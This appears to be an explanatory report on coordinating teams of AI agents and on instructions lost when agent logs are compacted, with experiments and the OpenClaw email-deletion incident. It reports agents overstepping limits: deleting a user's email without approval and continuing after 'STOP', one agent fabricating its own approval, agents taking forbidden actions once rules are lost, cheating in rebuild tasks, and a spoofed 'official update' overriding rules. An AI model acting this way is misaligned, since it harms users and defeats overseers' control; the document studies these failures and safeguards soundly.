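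With both models, the agent whose log was cleared made faster progress in the first hour on all three tasks. The agent that kept its log eventually caught up in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol's attempt to rebuild delta, a program that displays the differences between files. There, the agent that kept its log spent the first hour checking only the colouring of code, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The agents whose logs were cleared read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

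The researchers also gave the same code to a new team. The team improved it sooner than the single agent with the cleared log, but once both had spent the same amount of money, the team's score was about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1.5 points lower with GPT-6.1 Sol. In these runs, clearing the log helped a single agent about as much as subagents did for the same money.

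## A shared database in place of a shared transcript

The agents whose logs the researchers cleared every three hours could keep working because their code and notes were in files. A team of agents can work in a similar way if they keep their findings in a shared database and each looks up only what it needs.

### Why a thousand agents can't share one log

If a job requires ten 500-token messages from each of a thousand agents, a shared log would grow to 5 million tokens, five times what fits in a model's context window. Even with an unlimited window, the agents would read about 25 billion tokens in total, by the same calculation that gave 410,000 for a team of four.

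Suppose the agents save the same messages as notes in a database instead. Before writing each of its ten notes, an agent looks up two notes by other agents. This takes two requests, one to send the query and one to write the note once the results are in its log. The agent rereads its whole log for each request, including everything it has looked up. Over the ten rounds it reads about 155,000 tokens, so the team reads about 155 million, less than a hundredth of the total for the shared log. Doubling the number of agents would double the team's total, compared with quadrupling it for a shared log.

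The saving depends on each agent finding the right two notes among thousands. A warning stored in a database reaches only the agents whose queries return it, whereas a shared log shows it to every agent, including those that would not have searched for it.

### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language like Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic published the first complete formalization on 4 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who was formalizing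 a more modern proof, explains that Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's original argument.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that Claude's early attempts failed, with the agents losing track of the project's state and no longer working together effectively. Moving to Prove2Me, a platform for formalizing mathematics, solved this problem.

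Prove2Me has a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Suppose an agent can't prove a theorem directly but sees that it would follow from two lemmas (smaller theorems). It adds both to the graph and links them to the theorem. Another agent asks which unproved statements are ready to work on, receives one of the lemmas and proves it. Every statement has its own file, which Lean can check separately, so dozens of agents can work at the same time without editing the same files.

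An agent can use a finished lemma without reading the log of the agent that proved it. Lean has checked the proof, so the lemma's one-line statement is enough. Ordinary software rarely comes with such a reliable summary, which is how the two functions in the expenses example came to use different units.

### A thousand agents and a general-purpose database

In November Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. This team had one lead agent and 999 helpers. Martin and colleagues told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about any unclear task. They gave no other guidance on how to organise the team, though their software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

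Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine with no internet access. When the agents shared a single machine instead, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The agents shared a Git repository, which tracked changes to the project's files, and a Postgres database. The repository held the Lean code and the plans. Each agent wrote proofs on its own branch, a separate line of changes, and submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them. The database held instructions, and the agents also used it to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

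A database works better than a log for some operations, such as claiming a task. An agent can send a single command that enters its name as the owner of task 12, but only if that field is empty. If two agents send the command at the same moment, the database carries out one first. The second command then fails because the field is filled, and the agent that sent it picks another task. Neither agent has to read anything about the others. In a shared log, both could announce that they were taking task 12 before either had read the other's message. Martin and colleagues chose a database partly because it can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents.

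Agents can also coordinate through Git. In an earlier prototype at Anthropic, agents used Git to claim tasks, and if two tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose a different one. The prototype had no lead agent and no other way for agents to communicate, and each agent usually took the "next most obvious" problem.

The table compares the two Fermat teams. The November figures for tokens and lines come from Anthropic's statements that the team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

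| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Team | dozens of agents | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and direction from a researcher | Git and a Postgres database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

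The November team wrote enough to fill a million-token context window 2,000 times. The average agent wrote 2 million tokens, so even its own work would not have fitted in one.

But the second team had a considerable head start. It received a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It also received a list of 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way. The list served part of the purpose of Prove2Me's graph by dividing the theorem into pieces before any agent started. The newer model may also account for some of the improvement. Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment. It shows that an ordinary database is enough to coordinate 1,000 agents on work that divides this well, but it doesn't show that a database is better than the graph.

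Adding agents may not have greatly increased the work done at any one time. The November agents each wrote about 70,000 tokens an hour, while the September agents each wrote more than 200,000, even if there were as many as 100 of them. Many of the November helpers probably spent much of the run waiting for the lead to assign them work or for Lean to finish checking a proof.

### A short text that every agent reads

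Some discoveries are useful to every agent, but an agent that hasn't heard of them won't look them up. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, therefore gives every agent a small part of the store at startup. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes this part, a folder called the "field guide" where the agents record surprising findings. The folder has a fixed line limit, so it can't grow with the team the way a shared log does.

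Cursor used the guide while a swarm of agents rebuilt SQLite, a database program, from its manual. An older version of the swarm had struggled with the same task, as Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a summary of Lin's post, reports that the old swarm ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways. The old swarm also built three packages for the same purpose. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts. One change was to make the planning agents write their decisions in a shared place, so that two of them would not build the same thing.

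The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, also fell from 68,000 to 1,000, so each commit may have been almost as likely to cause a conflict as before. Cursor changed several things at once, so the totals don't show how much each one contributed.

### An organiser with 20 meetings

The same choice applies to messages between agents. Usually the software adds each message to the recipient's log when it arrives. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) calls this push and compares it with pull, in which messages wait in an inbox outside the log and the recipient's own rules determine what it reads and keeps.

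In their first experiment, an agent organises between 2 and 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees who have private calendars. After two rounds of replies, the researchers randomly pick one meeting that is still open and has a possible time. The organiser has to propose new times for that meeting, and the researchers count how often it proposes times that an invitee has already rejected.

The organiser either keeps every reply or has a small memory of at most 1,500 tokens. With the small memory, it must choose what to keep before it is told which meeting will come up. As a control, the software gives it exactly the conversation it needs, which the researchers treat as perfect retrieval. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Terra for 20 meetings.

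| What the organiser kept | Proposals that repeated rejected times |
|---|---|
| Every reply | about 11% |
| The newest replies | 97% |
| The most recently active conversations, whole | 80% |
| Conversations chosen by the model | 58% |

The organiser did almost as well with every reply in its log as with perfect retrieval, however many meetings it had. But the full log used many more tokens, 10.5 times as many as perfect retrieval at 20 meetings.

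Dropping the oldest messages did so much damage because replies about different meetings arrive mixed together. The newest replies come from many meetings, and the organiser has lost the earlier rejections for nearly all of them. Its record of a meeting may look usable but lack the reply that matters. Keeping whole conversations avoids such gaps, but the meeting that comes up may not be among those kept. If the memory has room for four conversations out of 20, for example, it holds the right one only a fifth of the time.

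The inbox therefore reduced the errors from 97% to 80% or 58% with the same amount of memory, and it used far fewer tokens than the full history. But the organiser still repeated rejected times in more than half of its proposals, which is too often to be much use. Perfect retrieval did far better because the software chose the conversation after it knew which meeting mattered. A database can do the same if it keeps every reply and the agent asks for the right meeting, whereas an agent that discards messages in advance has to guess which ones it will need.

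The exact figures depend on the prompt. An earlier difference between full history and perfect retrieval disappeared when Sreedhar and colleagues corrected the instructions. All their models came from one company. At two meetings, the memory rules performed about equally well.

### A list of promises

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested the other side of the exchange, an agent that receives up to 20 invitations and must not promise the same hour twice. In 60 to 69% of cases, the agent offered an hour it had already promised, even though the full history contained all its earlier replies and every test included a free hour.

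Keeping whole conversations didn't help, because the agent's promises were spread across all of them and the model had to collect them before it could use them. A short list of the hours promised for each open meeting reduced the error rate to 28% at 20 invitations. So what agents write to a store, and in what form, can matter as much as how much of it they read.

### Finding one message among many

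Choosing what to read also uses tokens. In another test, an agent had 32 incoming messages and could read only some of them. When it could read four, the model found the relevant message in 77% of cases by choosing from one-line descriptions, while every other rule found it in fewer than half. The model's selection used nearly five times as many tokens as perfect retrieval. When the agent could read 16, a simpler rule, reading messages with a refundable deposit first, found every relevant message with about a quarter of the tokens that the model's selection used. This rule works as long as nuisance senders don't pay the deposit. When an attacker offered twice the required amount, genuine requests went unread.

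The researchers also simulated societies of 1,000 to 16,000 agents, in which one agent had to find others with a shared interest despite heavy spam. When agents read messages in order of arrival, it found none of them. The researchers had chosen the amount of spam to produce that result, so it is weak evidence about normal traffic. With the deposit rule and a good directory, the agent found about 60% of them at every society size.

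Missed messages do more damage when agents forward requests. When only half the agents in a network of 1,005 used the deposit rule, direct requests reached 42% as many of the right agents as when everyone used it, and forwarded requests reached only 5% as many. These figures are close to what we would expect if each request had an even chance of getting through each inbox. Half would get through one inbox, and about 8% would get through 3.7, the average length of the forwarding paths.

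### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares a team of agents that shared a forum with agents that worked alone. The team's 45 agents, all running on Claude Mythos Preview with the same prompt, searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities and could use the forum to coordinate. Anthropic asked them to review each other's findings, which offers some protection against agents relying on false posts. A separate agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. The agents that worked alone each searched a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned to them.

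The team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 each. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 each. But roughly half of the vulnerabilities the team found were outside the core directories, where the independent agents were not looking. If only those in the core directories are counted, the team used about 200,000 tokens for each, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

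Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, and the independent agents found nine that the team missed. The agents with the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search. The forum may explain some of that, and their freedom to look anywhere may explain some too. Anthropic could separate the two effects by giving another 45 agents the same freedom without a forum.

Searching for vulnerabilities is easy to share because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository, and all the games were bad. In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes but merged few of them, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files.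 Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents shared a lot of code and still merged most of their changes.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment, before any of them can read what the others are doing. When 30 agents started together in an early version of the game experiment, 18 created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". A database that lets only one agent claim each task can prevent this duplication, but a forum post can't if all the agents post at once.

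A shared database is also only as useful as the information agents put into it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents could all speak to each other, but they either kept quiet about what they alone knew or failed to press it against the apparent consensus.

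### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in all these teams nominally had a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each work for a different user. It cites products, such as a DoorDash tool, that now let several people's agents fill one group cart. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios of this kind in four settings and compared a team of such agents with a single agent that served everyone.

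In the first setting, researchers' agents share a token budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers' agents compete to get their changes merged before a deadline. In the third, agents for urgent patients book appointments at a full clinic and have to find new times for the patients they displace. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

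The table gives average scores as percentages. Each row has its own measure, so scores can't be compared across rows. The teams in the table could exchange messages.

| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | value of finished jobs, relative to the best plan | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging changes | value of merged changes, relative to the best plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
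| Clinic | urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Group meal or trip | special request honoured | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The single agent has every user's request in one log, so it can weigh them against each other, but in the teams often no agent did this. As the token-budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. With a lead told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

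The agents in the clinic share a calendar and patient notes, and in one version they can't message each other. In the episodes run in both versions, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases with only the notes and calendar, and in 70% when they could also send messages. Qwen3.8 Max also did better without messages, while GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better with them.

Missing information explained only part of the clinic's failures. In the scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts for 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book properly. In 57% of cases, the agent that last acted for the patient had them all. These agents often booked a later day rather than displace a routine appointment. Stricter instructions raised the team's score from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's. They required agents to book urgent patients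 the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call.

### Making agents read before they order

In the group meals and trips, much of the problem was timing. Agents sent each other direct messages, but an agent could place the order before a message had entered its log. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94 to 99% of completed orders, but the request was in its log when it ordered in only 47 to 67%. Orders honoured the request 56 to 68% of the time when it was in the log, compared with 19 to 36% when it was not.

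Paliskara and colleagues tested a safeguard on teams that had failed. If an agent tried to place the order with unread messages waiting, the ordering software rejected the order and returned an instruction to read them first. Some failures are due to chance, so the researchers also reran the same cases without the safeguard.

| Change | Opus 5: failed cases rescued | Sonnet 5: failed cases rescued |
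|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and approval by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The safeguard lets the agent decide when to read its messages until it is about to do something that affects everyone. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, presumably because the lead could still do so without reading the others' messages.

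Written rules helped less than the single agent did. The researchers added house rules to the prompts of new teams, such as not ordering until everyone had something in the cart and not changing another person's items without asking that person's agent. The share of requests honoured rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5. More than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items still came before any message from the agent concerned, even though every agent's log contained the rule against them.

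## Instructions lost when a long log is summarised

The agents that ordered group meals broke house rules that were still in their logs. An agent can also lose a rule altogether when its software shortens a log that has become too long. Most coding agents do this by compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. Of the 57 coding sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, 42 included at least one compaction, for a total of 169.

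### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, summarises a long log. After each reply, the client checks whether the log has reached a limit, which in most agents is 90 to 95% of the context window. If it has, the client asks a model to summarise it. This is usually the model that has been doing the work, though a developer can assign a cheaper one.

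The request for a summary covers finished and current work, the files involved, the next steps, the reasons for technical decisions, and any "constraints, or preferences that should persist". The client then starts a new log with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some other agents also keep the latest turns or the current files word for word. On Anthropic's newest models, however, the thinking blocks in those turns can fail the prefix check. When the new log reaches the limit, the model summarises it too, including the earlier summary.

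Summaries are very short compared with the logs they replace. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), open models summarised logs of 100,000 tokens, and the average summary was 349 to 857 tokens long, depending on the model and the material. Summaries of 10,000-token logs were not much shorter, so a longer log loses a larger share of its contents.

The model summarising a log has to choose what to keep before it knows what the agent will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that each later compaction works from an earlier summary, so it can only lose more information. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), models tend to give every fact in a log equal weight, except that they overemphasise repeated ones. A rule that the user stated once, hours ago, is therefore at a disadvantage to details that recur.

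### Dropping messages and clearing tool results

A client can shorten a log by dropping the oldest messages instead of summarising them. This needs no extra model call, but it usually removes the user's original request first, along with any rules in it.

Alternatively, the client can clear old tool results. It keeps every message and tool call but replaces old output, such as the contents of a file, with a short placeholder. The user's instructions stay in the log, and the agent can run a command again if it needs the output.

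*The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that clearing old output worked as well as summarising it when agents fixed software bugs, and clearing was consistently the cheapest option. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, agents solved 54.8% of the bugs with clearing and 53.8% with summaries. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they solved 35.6% with clearing and 36.0% with summaries, but clearing was five points ahead when thinking was switched on. According to JetBrains Research (2025), the commercial coding tools Cursor and Warp were using summaries at the time.

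The finding seems to hold for somewhat newer models. Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex on much longer tasks, such as reproducing the code behind a research paper. Clearing old results did about as well as summaries alone on that task, and no method clearly beat ordinary summaries on any of the three benchmarks. But the client in these tests still wrote a summary whenever clearing didn't free enough space. In a run of many hours, the agent's own messages and commands eventually fill the window too, so clearing can only delay the need for a summary.

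Clearing old pages may require more caution in search agents. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* reports that it helps in some conditions but does harm when it removes evidence the model would have used.

Other shortcuts were riskier for some models than for others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6's score did not clearly change. Removing old reasoning before the summary had the same effect on both models.

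Salle and colleagues point out that *The Complexity Trap* could not have detected lost rules, because both of its methods kept the original task in the log.

### A rule that drops out of the summary

Suppose a user gives an agent a folder of 4,000 photos and writes, "Find the duplicates and blurry ones so I can free up some space. Ask me before deleting anything." The agent goes through the photos and writes the names of the bad ones in a file. After 2,500 photos, the log reaches its limit and the client compacts it.

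| Information in the log | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The user wants to free up space by removing duplicates and blurry photos | yes |
| The agent has checked 2,500 of 4,000 photos | yes |
| The file `candidates.txt` lists 310 photos to delete | yes |
| The agent must ask before deleting anything | no |

The next request contains the system prompt, this summary and the word "Continue". The agent checks the other 1,500 photos and adds 190 names to the file. It then deletes all 500 photos, because nothing in its input gives it a reason to wait.

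Every statement in the summary is true, and the agent did not need the missing rule until it had finished checking. If the summary had left out the number of photos or the name of the file, the agent could have found them in the folder, but the rule existed only in the conversation.

The agent also has no sign that anything is missing, although some clients tell it that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that an agent that doesn't know what the client removed has little reason to look for it.

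### The OpenClaw incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had deleted email without her permission.

Simon Willison, a programmer, quotes Yue's account on his weblog. Yue had asked the agent to look at her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox she had used for weeks, but her real inbox was far larger. Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Yue had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent,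 and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox. TechBriefly (2026) gives more than 200 emails, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes the agent trashing or archiving hundreds. The smaller figures are more consistent with Yue having stopped the agent partway.

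Yue says the large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, since the size of the inbox was the obvious difference from her successful trials. But it is her inference, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her instead of stating it as fact. Confirming it would require seeing the summary. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue also said that leftover instructions to "be proactive" might have contributed. She had deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed some.

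Compaction also doesn't explain why her messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its turn, or the agent may have received them and carried on.

TechBriefly reports that the agent later acknowledged violating her instructions and saved a new rule in its memory against bulk email operations without explicit approval.

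### Rebuilding the inbox

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with 460 emails, most of them from a public Enron collection. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not act until the user told it to. Reading everything took about 157,000 tokens, and the client compacted the log when it reached 100,000. After that, the simulated user wrote only messages such as "Keep going."

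The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, varying the wording of the user's first message after compaction. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. This fell to 13 when the user's first message restated the rule about approval.

Of the 25 continuations whose summaries kept the rule, two (8%) led to deletions, compared with 28 (37%) of the 75 whose summaries did not. This fits Yue's explanation, although 20 summaries are a small sample. Compaction also came late in the job, when an agent is more likely to start deleting anyway. A better control would have let some agents finish with the full log, but the whole inbox would not have fitted in this model's context window.

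Restating the rule did not always make the agent follow it. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

### Nine rules and seven models

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compares how agents respond to the same request with and without compaction. Each test begins with a rule, continues with a series of harmless tasks and ends with a request that the rule forbids. For example, the rule might forbid emailing anyone outside the company, and the last request might be to send a contract to an external lawyer. Software checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, so no model has to judge the result.

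Five of the nine rules are company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English, that a model would have no reason to follow unless someone stated them. The other four concern actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. The table shows the percentage of 27 runs in which each model performed the forbidden action.

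| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full log | After compaction | After compaction, rule restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Stating a rule reduced violations from 47% to zero, and compaction undid almost two thirds of that reduction. Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek's violation rate was higher after compaction than with no rule. But the difference was only six runs out of 27.

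The effect came almost entirely from the company policies. Violations of these policies rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 points for the other four rules. Training still discourages a model from deleting a production database, but a company's spending limit appears only in the model's input.

Policy violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Three models broke the company policies in 7 to 13% of runs when they worked from GLM-5.1's summaries. When GLM-5.1 worked from DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke them in 53% of runs. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in a long, unsummarised log, so the length of the log was not the cause.

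Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%, so clients that allow longer summaries should lose fewer rules. Dropping the oldest messages led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for summarising. A method that always kept the oldest turn had no violations. Four rounds of compaction in a row raised violations to 78%.

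The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was in the log. Compaction had no effect on rules in a system message, which clients normally keep. Violations rose by 50 points for rules in a user message, 45 for rules in a memory entry and 33 for rules in a tool result.

### Which instructions survive

Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into long logs to find out which ones get lost in summaries. Some restricted the agent's actions or its use of private information, while others set a working method, a preference or a format. The summaries kept about 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the material.

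An instruction's position made a large difference to whether it was kept. In one set of agent logs, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the instructions from the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last. Marking an instruction as important usually helped. Repeating it usually helped too, although most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary users. The researchers built the chat logs by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as no longer applying.

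Salle and colleagues found much smaller losses in 44 real sessions with Claude Code. They extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and the summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries lost only 6% of descriptions of what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write summaries to help the agent continue, which it can do without knowing what is off limits.

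They also tested whether summaries kept three rules against cheating in a task where agents rebuild an existing program: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. Although the models were explicitly asked to include constraints, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

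Averaged over the models, the first summary of a run left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Some of that increase is probably because most of the later summaries came from models that dropped more rules from the start. At the lowest limit, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, while Opus 4.6 compacted about five times.

### Whether agents break the rules they lose

Dropping a rule from a summary does harm only if the agent then breaks that rule. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance. In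 10 of the 12 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated, it had started before the first compaction.

This is consistent with Chen's much larger effect, because every one of Chen's tests ended with a request for the forbidden action, whereas an agent rebuilding a program may never have a reason to go online. Losing a rule is most dangerous when the task gives the agent a reason to take the forbidden action, such as deleting email while cleaning up an inbox.

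### Rules that weaken at each handoff

The same thing can happen when one agent sends another a brief or a report. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "constraint drift" for the way a safety rule gradually stops governing what agents do as they summarise, delegate and use tools. In their example, a rule against deleting anything outside a program's login module turns into "clean up irrelevant files". Permissions can widen too, so that an agent meant only to read a configuration ends up editing it. The group may break the original rule even though each agent follows the instructions it received.

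Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured what happens when a handoff weakens a rule without deleting it. In one case, a reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before it goes to a supplier. The missing approval appears in the handoff note, but only as a formality for later. The receiving agent can't see the original policy and sends the document.

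The table shows results for several kinds of handoff, all of which began with a reviewer that had correctly identified the problem.

| Kind of handoff | Rule lost or weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Rule passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary with fixed fields for the rule | 27.8% | 0% |
| Rule absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
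| Summary of summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The researchers designed these handoffs to put pressure on the rule. They also had the receiving agent proceed if it saw only a caveat, which made some of the violations almost inevitable. The figures therefore show what can happen once a rule has weakened, but not how often ordinary handoffs weaken one.

When the researchers restored the full rule in 64 damaged notes, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only a label that the problem blocked the action also reduced them to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. The agent usually went ahead when it was told that approval was missing but not that it had to wait.

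Doubts can disappear in the same way. In a simulated company described in *EAIR* (2026), 137 of 146 summaries at the first handoff left out the uncertainty a manager had expressed.

Summaries can also introduce instructions that nobody gave. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 the agent's mistake came from carrying out a specific entry in the summary. An agent can't tell which entries record facts and which the summarising model inferred. The Hermes agent therefore begins every summary with a notice to treat it as background and "NOT as active instructions". The notice could stop the agent from acting on an invented next step, but might also make it less likely to follow a real rule that survived only in the summary.

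### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store rules separately and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning, and it produced the zeros in the last column of the table of seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens. Agents completed 99% of permitted requests with the pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the full log, so pinning did not make them overcautious. It also causes little loss of caching, because compaction discards the cached conversation anyway.

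To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction to a list. The client then added the list after the summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, adding the list raised the share of correct answers from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96%. But the small model only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws could stay there.

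A model may not follow a rule even when it is pinned. When a later message falsely claimed to be an official update that replaced the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10%.

Users can also repeat a rule themselves, but the inbox experiment suggests that this is less dependable. Repeating a rule works best just after compaction, and users may not notice when compaction happens.

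Saving a rule in a file protects it only if the client loads the file into the new log or the agent knows to open it. In one test, Salle and colleagues saved the entire log to disk before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. This did not improve any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not test whether agents used the file to recover rules. The rule that Yue's agent wrote into its memory will also help after the next compaction only if the software supplies it again.

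### Enforcing rules in software

Software can also block an action regardless of what is in the log. In Wang and colleagues' inbox, the deletion tool worked without any approval, so the model's memory of the rule was the only safeguard. If the tool had required the user to press a button before it deleted anything, the missing line in the summary would not have mattered. The ordering software that rejected orders while messages were unread likewise did not rely on the model remembering a rule.

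Li and colleagues propose a general version for teams of agents. The software keeps the current rules and each agent's permissions outside the conversation, and checks every risky action against them before it happens. An agent fixing the login module could write only to that module's folder, and a command to delete one of its tests would fail. The software has to recognise what each command will do, which can be difficult. Yue's agent acted by typing commands, so a confirmation button on a single "delete email" tool might not have stopped it.

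In Sun and colleagues' experiment, just telling the agent to check for permission cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6% with the same damaged notes. Giving the agent the result of a permission lookup cut forbidden actions to zero. The notes remained wrong, so another agent that read them later without the same check could still take forbidden actions.

Software can easily check a recipient's address, a price or a call to a deletion tool. It is much harder to write a check for an instruction to work through a problem in a certain order or leave a text's style alone. Many of the working instructions that Claude Code's summaries tended to lose are similarly hard to check, so pinning is probably the better option for them.

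## Outdated and planted instructions that remain in the log

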